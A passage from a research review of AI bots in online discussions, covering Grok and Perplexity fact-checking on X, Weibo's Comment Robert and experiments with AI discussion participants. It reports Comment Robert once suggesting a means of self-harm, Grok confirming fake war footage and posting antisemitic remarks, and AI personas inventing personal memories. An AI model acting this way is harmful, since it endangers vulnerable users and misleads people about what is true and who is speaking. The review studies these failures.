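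People do use Grok to settle disputes, but this is probably a minority of its use, and the evidence on how often it happens is fairly thin. Migliarini and colleagues used software to group the threads into 1,112 topics, and most of the largest were political or social controversies, such as Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. But a question about Ukraine may just be a request for news. Counts of prompts by purpose are a better guide. Debate made up 12.5% of prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample, and some of the verification requests must also have come from people in the middle of an argument.

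Migliarini and colleagues also compared Grok's posts with people's replies in the same threads. The human replies averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies, while Grok's averaged 38.8 and 2.55. A few posts in very popular threads raise these averages, and the typical Grok reply has no likes. After adjusting for thread popularity, the researchers estimated that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's, and they wrote that Grok "systematically discourages active discussion".

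The gap in replies may largely result from how the researchers collected the threads. They started from a post by Grok and worked upward through the posts that led to it. Every human post on that path therefore had at least one reply, while the Grok post at the bottom may have had none.

Consider the simplest case, in which a person tags Grok under someone else's post, Grok answers, and nobody else joins in. The person's post has one reply, which is Grok's, and Grok's post has none. The researchers' statistical model compares the natural logarithm of the number of replies plus one, so the difference is

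ln(0 + 1) − ln(1 + 1) = −0.69

The researchers converted such differences into percentages, so that −0.69 would mean 50% fewer replies. Their estimate was −0.47, which they converted to 37.5% fewer. A gap of that size could appear even if people were just as willing to reply to Grok as to each other. This problem doesn't affect likes, where the gap is much smaller.

Even a real shortage of replies to Grok would be hard to interpret. If a user asks where a surname comes from and nobody replies to the answer, the question has probably been settled. In a political argument, people Grok contradicted may have accepted its answer or left without changing their minds. People may also have missed the answer, seen no point in arguing with a program, or carried on arguing elsewhere in the thread.

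Reply counts alone do not show whether Grok settles disputes or ends conversations without settling them. To find out, researchers would have to follow the people who were arguing before Grok joined the thread and check whether they kept posting and whether they conceded anything. They would also have to compare how similar arguments ended without Grok. Because X has no equivalent of the delta on r/ChangeMyView, they would need to ask participants what they believed.

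The student discussions of Thanksgiving suggested that an AI participant can displace human conversation, but those students had not summoned the AI. On X, some users summon Grok and then argue with it. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 18.6% of prompts from users who appeared more than once were for debate, compared with 10.3% of prompts from users who appeared once.

### Personal attacks on people who correct others

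People who correct false claims in public risk abuse, and asking Grok to do it might spare them. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 corrections of false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and mass shootings. In 50 of them, users disputed the claim in their own words, and in the other 50 they called on Grok or quoted it. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had received at least one reply that attacked the writer personally, compared with none of the 50 involving Grok.

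Chance can't explain such a large difference, although with only 50 cases the true rate of attacks on Grok corrections could be as high as about 7%. The main weakness is the sampling. Caramancion drew the corrections at random, but from a pool built through keyword searches on five heated topics chosen in advance. The 72% therefore doesn't estimate how often corrections on X attract abuse, and the pattern may be different on calmer subjects.

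The sample also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. When people wrote a correction in their own words, that reply would normally have come from another user, but when they tagged Grok, the bot's answer may have counted as the reply. Some of the Grok corrections may therefore have had no replies from people who could have insulted the writer. Caramancion does not report how many people replied to each kind of correction.

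The corrections also differed in content. Asking Grok whether a claim was true counted as a correction, and a question is gentler than telling someone they are wrong. People who prefer to ask may be more polite in general. The study counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so it would have missed anger directed at the bot. One user in Migliarini and colleagues' threads told Grok, "Shut up unsouled machine".

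Caramancion acknowledges that the study cannot show that Grok prevents hostility. But the study does give a reason to run an experiment in which volunteers correct false posts either in their own words or by tagging Grok, chosen at random. The researchers would need to count human replies as well as attacks, because a correction that nobody answers exposes its author to no attacks but may do little for the discussion.

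### Comment Robert

According to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Comment Robert picks the posts it replies to at random. In one of the paper's examples, a user hopes to win concert tickets in a lottery, and Robert replies with the wish that every city on the user's music map be "sold out". The bot became popular in early 2024 and had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025.

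People who had received comments from Robert founded the "Robert Victims Alliance", a Weibo community with over 390,000 members who share screenshots of their encounters. Chen and colleagues collected about 4,100 submissions from 2024, of which 3,946 were usable. A typical submission contained the user's original post, Robert's reply and the user's reaction.

Most submissions were about private life, including relationships, self-image, studies and work. Others were about fan communities, sexuality or public events, and one debate was about whether high-speed trains should sell sanitary pads. Some users thanked Robert or called it "little radish head", while others were angry at replies they found sarcastic or insincere.

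Chen and colleagues used software to score how positive each text was. Negative posts were often followed by more positive reactions, and the researchers suggest that Robert may sometimes improve people's moods. However, an unusually gloomy post is likely to be followed by something less gloomy whatever the reply says, and the study did not compare these users with others who received a human reply or no reply. Users may also have written their reactions to amuse the Alliance, in which case the reactions are poor evidence of how they felt when Robert replied.

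A second program scored Robert's replies for toxicity and found little. When the researchers read a selection of the replies, they found hostility that the program had missed. Robert sometimes left exaggerated praise under ordinary posts, which users took as mockery. In a much more serious case, a user complained that their razor blades had been confiscated, and an early version of Robert suggested another means of self-harm. The suggestion was lightly worded and contained no insults, so a program looking for abusive language had little to detect. Researchers who use such scores to measure debate quality could also miss sarcasm between people.

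All of the screenshots came from users who chose to share them, and people have little reason to share a dull reply. If 1% of Robert's replies were cruel, and users submitted one in ten of those but only one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the submissions would be cruel. The same selection applies to unusually funny or kind replies. The study therefore shows the range of things Robert has posted, but not how common any of them are.

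Chen and colleagues also argue that Robert helps to shape public conversation in China. They found that submissions about social issues and sensitive topics attracted more likes, reposts and comments than others. But those figures measure interest in the Alliance's posts, and the researchers did not check whether people talked more, or differently, in the original threads after Robert commented.

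Weibo may be able to measure how Comment Robert affects what people write. If the bot really does choose posts at random, the company could compare the comments people left under posts it replied to with those under posts it skipped.

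## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers: accuracy and effect on belief

Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, has run an account on X that answers tagged questions much as Grok does. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied both bots as fact-checkers. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests to check a post, made between February and September 2025, and compared the bots' verdicts with each other and with those of professional fact-checkers. They also ran a survey experiment to test whether such verdicts change what people believe.

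### Who asks, and about whose posts

People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a summary on Bluesky, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

Users of both parties asked for fact-checks more often on posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be questioned. Grok and Perplexity also both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, even though Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent backer of Donald Trump. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers or panels of ordinary people found the same pattern. But the bots checked only posts that somebody thought worth questioning, so these figures don't measure how accurate each party's supporters are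 in general.

### Why estimates of the share of fact-checks differ

Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Bobek and colleagues found a higher share, classing 17.8% of the Grok prompts in their sample as verification.

The two samples differ in several ways. Bobek and colleagues studied only Grok, included every language, covered the first twelve weeks of tagging, and kept only prompts Grok had answered. Language and timing probably don't explain much of the gap, because Mei and colleagues found 21.7% in a later, English-only sample.

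The definition of a fact-check probably matters more. In Bobek and colleagues' study, a language model read each prompt with Grok's reply and an earlier post from the thread, then assigned the prompt one of nine purposes. This method could easily count a question such as "Did he really vote for that?" as verification, while a stricter count of explicit requests would exclude it. Labeling errors can also inflate an uncommon category. If 8% of prompts were fact-checks, and the model labeled all of those correctly but mislabeled one in ten of the others as fact-checks, the measured share would be 17.2%.

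Even the lower share amounts to roughly 7,000 requests a day. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by March 2026, tens of thousands of X users were asking Grok for a fact-check every day.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues measured accuracy by having professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. The table's Grok-4 figure comes from Rand's summary and is for the model accessed through xAI's API, the interface for programmers, not the bot on X.

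| Comparison | Share of verdicts that agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok bot and Perplexity bot | 52.6% |
| Grok bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok-4 through the API and fact-checkers | 64% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

The first row covers all posts that both bots rated. On 13.6% of these, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. On another 33.8%, the verdicts differed less sharply, for example when one bot called a claim false and the other called it partly true.

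The 54.5% agreement rate should be compared with 64.0%, the rate at which professional fact-checkers agree with each other, rather than with 100%. Professionals disagree about how to rate a claim that is accurate but misleading, or one that is mostly right but contains a wrong number.

The 64% is not a ceiling, however. Suppose that there are only two verdicts, true and false, and that each fact-checker is right with probability q and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

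q² + (1 − q)² = 0.64

which gives q ≈ 0.76. A bot that was always right would then agree with each fact-checker 76% of the time, and a bot that agreed 54.5% of the time would be right in about 59% of cases. The real ratings included verdicts between true and false. Agreement by luck is rarer when there are more options, so the bots were probably more accurate than this simple case suggests.

With a sample of 100 posts, the 95% margin of error for a single percentage is about 10 points either way, so the 3.2-point gap between the Grok and Perplexity bots could easily be chance. Renault and colleagues did find that both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Comparisons on the same posts are more precise than comparisons between separate samples, which may be why this second gap was detectable. But 100 posts are too few to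 show whether a bot is better on economics than on wars, or worse in the first hour after an event.

Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision of the study, with 1,555,275 requests and 188 posts rated by three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between these rates is 1.4 points, down from 9.5 in the earlier version, and is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Much of the change came from agreement between fact-checkers, which fell by almost 5 points, though the revision may also have compared a somewhat different set of Grok verdicts. The evidence that Grok agrees with fact-checkers less than they agree with each other is now weak. However, matching their agreement rate is a fairly low standard on these posts, since two fact-checkers disagreed in about two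 cases out of five.

### Agreement between bots

Wack and Warren checked 600 of Grok's verdicts from early 2026 against a Perplexity model that searches the web. When the Perplexity model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

These rates are much higher than the 52.6% in Renault and colleagues' study, but they exclude cases in which either model was undecided. Among the pairs of verdicts in that earlier study that either matched or flatly contradicted each other, about 79% matched. The two studies' results are therefore closer than the headline figures suggest, and the bots disagree mostly about whether a claim deserves a clear verdict.

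Two bots can also agree on something false, because they search the same web and may find the same bad sources. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X had both confirmed the story. Six of the 11 leading chatbots that NewsGuard questioned six days after the claim appeared also confirmed it. A user who asked a second bot for confirmation would have become more confident in the false story.

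Readers could catch some of these errors by checking Grok's sources, but Grok often doesn't identify them. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### A fake airport video

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents a failure from the same war. After Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, insisted that it was real, and challenged others to check it with Grok. The video received more than 6.8 million views. When the user tagged Grok himself, it contradicted him. Other people then tagged Grok 353 times under the post and received 312 replies.

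Those replies conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others confirmed the damage and attributed it to a Houthi missile attack in May. Grok also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases citing text that did not appear in the video. Before X displayed a Community Note under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

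Conflicting answers make it easy for users to get the one they want. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have had a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to share. People who asked once could learn that others had received the opposite answer only by reading further down the thread.

The note appeared at about 2:40 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok began citing it almost immediately. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still sometimes described the footage as real.

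Grok said that a second fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was authentic, and cited outlets such as CBS News and CNN. Their reports supported the claim that Iran had attacked Israel but were not evidence that this footage was genuine, which may explain why accurate news reports did not prevent the errors. Grok did better with a viral written claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about it and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

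### The incidents of May and July 2025

The airport errors varied from one reply to the next. In two other episodes in 2025, xAI made changes that altered Grok's replies in many unrelated threads at once.

In May, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies, even when asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. An AFP story in The Sun Malaysia reported that when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. Grok has no record of who edits its instructions and could only guess from what people had written, so its answer is not evidence. Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP she was especially concerned about how Grok handled sensitive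 subjects after it had been given pre-authorized answers.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologized. It said that a software update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post being answered, and that these had led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. DFRLab counted about 450,000 Grok posts over four days in June. At that rate, Grok would have written about 75,000 replies in 16 hours, though only some would have shown the fault.

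Grok's operator can change all of its answers overnight, whereas thousands of separate human fact-checkers, though they can be biased too, would not all change theirs at once. An average such as 54.5% agreement is therefore not guaranteed to hold next week. The operator can also correct every future reply just as quickly.

### Grok's performance in 2026

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini about circulating claims shortly before publishing its own articles on them. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors. Grok was involved in 26 and ChatGPT in nine. Most of the errors concerned images and videos. For example, Grok misidentified AI-generated footage of a cost-of-living protest as real, and a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv.

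Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be converted to an error rate. It also tested Grok 4 through the API, where it may behave differently from the bot on X. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. This could have made all the chatbots look worse. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

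Mantzarlis reported in March 2026 that Grok had confidently given users false information about several breaking stories, including US strikes on Iran and the attack at Bondi Beach. He advised against relying on it for any single fast-moving story. But he thought its assessments might be right more often than wrong overall, and might improve over time.

Both judgments fit the rest of the evidence, which suggests that Grok is reasonably reliable when people have already written about a claim, and much less so when someone posts a new image or video of an event that is still unfolding. Only about 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's early-2026 data were about whether an image or video was authentic, so Grok could do badly on these requests and still have a respectable average. The share is probably higher during a war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes manipulated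 content in the Iran war that began in February 2026 as far greater in volume and reach than in earlier conflicts.

Tests of chatbots in general also give different results depending on the questions:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, on ten false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.
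- Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, so choosing the neighboring rating counted as a mistake.

Grok's answers often improve after people have checked the facts. Grok corrected several mistakes after Full Fact published articles about them, sometimes citing those articles. In one case it withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor.

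This dependence could become a problem if Grok discourages people from writing corrections. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch to project later activity, then compared the projection with actual activity afterward. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period for establishing a trend, and something else could have caused the drop. Bobek and colleagues found no such effect on individual posts, but that doesn't rule out a decline across the platform.

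### Do the fact-checks change beliefs?

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 2,159 US participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people. In the part about belief, the researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones.

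Human fact-checks raised participants' discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Participants who saw a true headline wrongly labeled false were 12.75 points less likely to believe it than people who saw no fact-check. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

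The human fact-checks had helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT 3.5 rarely confirmed. Grok routinely confirms claims. Of the posts it answered in Wack and Warren's sample, Grok rated 40.0% true and 37.9% false, and it gave a mixed verdict or declined to judge the rest. Some of those confirmations were wrong, but leaving true news unconfirmed, as ChatGPT 3.5 usually did, is no longer typical.

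More recent experiments have been more favorable to AI. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants, in which fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when a label said that AI had been involved. Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 US participants, some of whom saw AI fact-checks. The fact-checks moved beliefs towards the verdict, an effect the researchers describe as comparable in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking. For scale, DeVerna and colleagues found an effect of 18 points for human fact-checks, although studies vary widely.

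Persuasive fact-checks do harm when they are wrong. Suppose a correct reply moves a reader's belief towards the truth, and a wrong reply moves it equally far in the other direction. If a is the share of replies that are correct, the average benefit is (2a − 1) times the effect of a correct reply. At least 31% of the early replies under the airport video were wrong, so on this assumption their average benefit would have been at most 38% of that of a fact-checker that was always right.

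The survey also differs from X because participants saw what the researchers chose to show them, whereas on X the main reader of a verdict is usually the person who tagged Grok. If that person tagged Grok only to mock the post, they already disbelieved it, so a verdict of "false" would change their belief little.

### Partisan reactions

When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently. The study found no such split for Perplexity. The parties also differed sharply in how much they trusted Grok, so it was presumably Democrats who discounted its verdicts. The version of the experiment that named the bot is more realistic, because X shows the bot's name on every reply.

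The contrast with Perplexity suggests that people were reacting to Grok's reputation rather than to AI fact-checking itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of reputation more directly by introducing the same chatbot in different ways. The 2,144 US participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigration leaves fewer jobs for people already in the country. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party. A stronger version of this warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

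| Before the chat | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9–35%) |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16–40%) |

ChatGPT still changed many participants' minds after a warning, but fewer changed their minds completely. Without a warning, 34.4% gave up the belief or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. The warnings reduced persuasion among supporters of both parties. They also reduced it more than a message saying that AI models can be biased, but in no particular direction, so the suggestion that the chatbot favored the other side mattered.

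These were private conversations about economics, whereas a Grok fact-check is usually a single short public reply. ChatGPT had three chances to answer objections, which may have helped it overcome some of the distrust. Participants also read the warning just before the chat, while X users have had years to form an opinion of Musk. The 28% figure makes the split in Renault and colleagues' experiment easier to understand, but because of these differences it is not an estimate of how much persuasiveness Grok loses among Democrats.

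DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of chat transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and were more argumentative, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. If users react to Grok in the same way, a fact-check from a bot they consider hostile may prolong an argument instead of settling it.

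## Bots added to improve a discussion: two sets of experiments

Grok and Perplexity answer whatever users ask. Researchers have also designed bots to improve discussions, for example by raising points people have missed or replying to people others have ignored. Two teams compared groups that had such a bot with groups that did not. Both teams measured how well the discussions went but did not report whether anyone's opinion changed.

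### ArgumentBot

Vuk and colleagues built ArgumentBot to post missing arguments in ten-minute chats about AI in healthcare. Its list has 38 arguments for and against, such as faster diagnosis, lower costs, job losses and threats to privacy. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, it posts a randomly chosen argument that nobody has mentioned, regardless of what people are talking about at that moment. It never follows up on anyone's answer.

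The first experiment, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants, and the second, in December 2024, had 2,611. All were recruited in the UK through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The researchers put them in groups of four or five and randomly assigned each group to one version of the bot or to no bot. The second experiment added the two versions with an AI label. The table shows how many distinct arguments the people in an average group made.

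| Name shown in the chat | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

If the groups were spread evenly over the conditions, each difference from the "no bot" row has a margin of error of 0.8 to 0.9 arguments. The moderator's gains of 1.5 and 2.0 are clearly larger, but the gain of 0.8 for plain "Alex" in the second experiment is borderline.

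The main analysis counted the arguments each person made. The moderator raised this number by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. Plain "Alex" raised it by 0.16 in the first experiment but had no effect in the second, and "Alex (AI Participant)" had no detectable effect either. The benefit of a bot in an ordinary participant's role therefore did not replicate.

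The two measures can differ because a group's total counts each argument only once, however many people make it. If people repeat each other less, the total rises even though nobody makes more arguments. That may have happened in the groups with plain "Alex" in the second experiment, or the small rise in their total may be due to chance.

The chat software highlighted the moderators' messages in orange, so the experiments can't show whether people listen to moderators more than to fellow participants or only responded to the color. People did read the messages from plain "Alex". In the second experiment, those in its groups reported the largest increase in new arguments encountered (0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the moderator), but they didn't make more arguments themselves.

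Vuk and colleagues concluded that the AI label made no significant difference. The moderator's effect in the second experiment was 0.23 without the label and 0.15 with it. The 95% interval for the difference was about −0.20 to +0.04, so the label may have removed most of the moderator's effect or none of it. Healthcare AI is also an unusual subject for this test, because people may distrust an AI moderator that tells them how reliable AI is. Some participants may also have guessed that the unlabeled "Alex" was a bot, since all of its messages began with "Have you considered".

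### How much of the gain is people answering the bot?

To count arguments, the researchers removed the bot's messages and had OpenAI's GPT-4o match each remaining comment to the same list of 38 arguments that the bot used. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with the model's labels in 80% of cases. Because the list is shared, a person who merely repeats the bot's point adds an argument to the group's total.

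Repetition could account for the whole gain. The bot posts three arguments per chat, all of them missing at the time. If people picked up half of these and otherwise said exactly what they would have said anyway, the group's total would rise by 1.5, as it did in the first experiment. The rise of 2.0 for the moderator in the second experiment would require them to pick up two-thirds. (The true shares would have to be somewhat higher, since some of the three arguments would have come up later without the bot.)

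Two excerpts from the chats show how differently people responded. In one, the moderator said that AI can spot rare symptoms. A participant agreed, saying that AI would have much larger databases and could replace a nurse in detecting problems. Someone else then asked about mass unemployment among nurses. The bot's message had led participants to the subject of jobs, which it hadn't mentioned. In the other chat, plain "Alex" pointed out that fitting AI into existing healthcare systems can be difficult. Nobody answered, and the participants kept talking about efficiency and jobs.

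Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adopted the bot's arguments or thought of new ones because of them, but they did not measure how much each contributed. A reanalysis of the chat logs could separate the two effects. For groups with a bot, it would exclude the three arguments that the bot posted. For groups without a bot, it would run the selection program on the logs and exclude the three arguments that the bot would have posted, because scoring only those groups on all 38 arguments would give them an unfair advantage. Any remaining gain would consist of arguments that the bot prompted but did not supply.

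A gain from repetition alone could still be useful, since the aim is to get people to consider points they would have missed. It would be less impressive, though, because a printed list of arguments might do the same. The experiments did not include a group that received such a list.

Participants' own ratings also suggest a limited benefit. They reported seeing more new arguments when the bot was present, but they could have been counting the bot's own. In both experiments, people in groups with and without the bot gave similar ratings of how wide a range of viewpoints the discussion had allowed.

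### Participation and representation

Vuk and colleagues expected the bot to make participation more equal, because people who hold a minority view may speak up once someone else has voiced it. They found no effect, but their test could hardly have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by their group's average, then compared these ratios between conditions. The ratios in a group always average 1, however unequal participation is.

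If everyone in a group of five writes four comments, the group average is four and each person's ratio to that average is 1. If one person writes 16 comments and the others write one each, the group average is still four. The ratios are now 4 for the first person and 0.25 for each of the others, but they still average 1. Comparing average ratios therefore can't distinguish an equal discussion from a very unequal one. The reported effects, which range from −0.015 to 0.002, are what this calculation would produce whatever the bot did. Whether ArgumentBot affects participation equality is unknown, but the researchers could find out by comparing the spread of the ratios.

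In the second experiment, participants were less likely to say that everyone had had an equal opportunity to contribute, by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations, with every version of the bot. In the first experiment, there was almost no difference on this question.

The researchers also asked participants how well their own views were represented, how freely they could express themselves, and whether the discussion included the perspectives of marginalized groups. They averaged the three answers into a representation score. In the second experiment, the bot lowered this score by 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.19 when it appeared as a moderator, whether or not it was labeled as AI. In the first experiment, the score fell by 0.09 overall, which could be due to chance.

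These drops are small, but the moderator's drop is almost as large as its gain in arguments per person. Vuk and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many participants felt that ten minutes was too short, and the bot interrupted three times with points that often had little to do with the conversation. The list also came from experts and left out fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt even less represented.

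### Threads written entirely by AI

Chakraborty and colleagues began with simulations to see what AI participants would write before letting them talk to people. They took 120 Reddit posts about technology, gaming, entertainment and relationships and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 add 15 comments to each, one after another. They gave the model either the post alone or the post with its first 5, 15 or 25 human comments.

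The researchers used the plain model and a version with 68 personas, each combining a writing style, an age group and a gender. They compared both versions with the original human threads and with Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write all the posts and comments.

| Threads | Semantic similarity | Words per comment | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Reddit | 0.225 | 34 | 0.14 | 0.108 |
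| Moltbook | 0.321 | 68 | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| AI with personas | 0.458 | 36 | 0.22 | 0.035 |
| Plain AI | 0.541 | 79 | 0.29 | 0.028 |

The AI comments were friendlier than the human ones and much more alike. Length may explain part of the difference in similarity between the two AI versions, since long comments on the same post have more room to overlap. It can't explain much of the difference between the personas and people, because the two wrote comments of almost equal length. A more likely reason is that one model wrote all 15 comments in a simulated thread, whereas a human thread usually has several authors. Giving the model different personas only partly makes up for that.

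The researchers also changed which personas took part, for example by raising the share of female personas in the technology threads to 80%. The average similarity across all subjects stayed at 0.459, but the technology discussions focused more on usability, caregiving and job loss. Other subjects shifted too, but only the technology shift persisted when the researchers changed the settings of their topic analysis. An operator who chooses the personas can therefore influence what a discussion is about without making it broader.

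Threads from Moltbook provide a check on whether these results are peculiar to GPT-5.2. Chakraborty and colleagues used 485 of them and found more variety than in their simulations, but less than among people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments on the site, written by about 185,000 active agents.

The agents on Moltbook run on a range of models, which may explain the added variety. But they also choose their own subjects, and often turn a conversation about relationships or entertainment into one about AI identity. The Moltbook threads didn't start from the same posts as the others, so the comparison is rough.

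### The Thanksgiving discussions

A simulation can't show how people respond to AI participants, so Chakraborty and colleagues ran the Thanksgiving discussions in November 2026. The 221 students came from a large marketing course at a US university and received extra credit. Three threads had no AI, three had plain AI participants and three had AI participants with personas. Each thread with AI had four AI participants. After every two human comments, the software chose one of the four at random and gave it a chance to post. About a third of the comments in these threads came from AI.

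The students had to post at least one comment and stay for six minutes, and they could come back at any time over four days. The software sent each new arrival to the thread with the fewest people instead of assigning threads at random. This probably did little harm to the comparison, because it spread early and late arrivals evenly over the three conditions.

| | No AI | Plain AI | AI with personas |
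|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Posted but received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity of students' comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Felt heard (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Willing to join another discussion (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Suspected AI in their thread | 61% | 66% | 64% |

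### Did the students know who was AI?

Unlike the users of r/ChangeMyView, the students knew that they might be talking to AI, because the consent form told all of them, including those in threads without AI. They did not know which participants were AI, because the AI comments carried no label and appeared under the same kind of invented display names as everyone else's.

The students also couldn't tell from the conversation whether AI was taking part. About as many suspected AI in the threads that had none (61%) as in the threads that did (64–66%). The consent form probably caused much of this suspicion, so the threads without AI were not quite ordinary human discussions. Students may be less inclined to answer a comment they suspect is from AI. If so, the 63% without a reply is higher than it would be on a forum where people assume everyone is human.

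Invented life stories were a problem here too. The personas used first-person language in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for plain AI, and often described personal experiences, such as a Thanksgiving dinner, that the model had made up. The stakes were much lower than on r/ChangeMyView, and the students had agreed to take part in a study that might include AI, but they were not told which memories were real.

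### Replies from AI and replies from people

Replies from the AI count as answers in the fall in unanswered students. In the threads with plain AI, 74 students wrote an average of 0.35 replies to each other, or about 26 in total. These could have reached at most 26 students, so at least 65% of the students received no reply from a person, which is no better than the 63% in the threads without AI.

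In the threads with personas, the students wrote roughly 37 replies to each other. Without AI, 35 student replies reached 27 students, because some students received more than one. If the 37 replies were spread the same way, about 61% of the students in the persona threads received no human reply. The entire improvement could therefore have come from the AI's own comments.

The plain AI may have drawn replies away from other students. It asked a question in 68% of its comments, and students answered 31% of them. When one student described a dog that had eaten the holiday meal, the AI asked whether enough was left to save dinner, and the student replied with the rest of the story. The personas asked fewer questions and received fewer answers (24%), while the students in those threads talked to each other as much as students without AI did. But the difference between 26 and 37 replies is only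 11 across six threads, and a single lively conversation could produce several of those.

Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that quick replies keep people in a discussion. Most students who got a reply within five minutes posted again, while slower replies tended to arrive after the student had left. Nobody in the threads without AI got a reply within five minutes, yet the share of students who posted a second time was practically the same in all three conditions. The link between quick replies and posting again may have nothing to do with the replies themselves, because students who stay longer are more likely to be there for a quick reply and more likely to post again, with or without AI.

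Students in the threads with plain AI still felt more heard than those in threads without AI, by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. The personas left even fewer students without a reply but produced no such gain, perhaps because asking about a student's story shows more interest than replying with another story.

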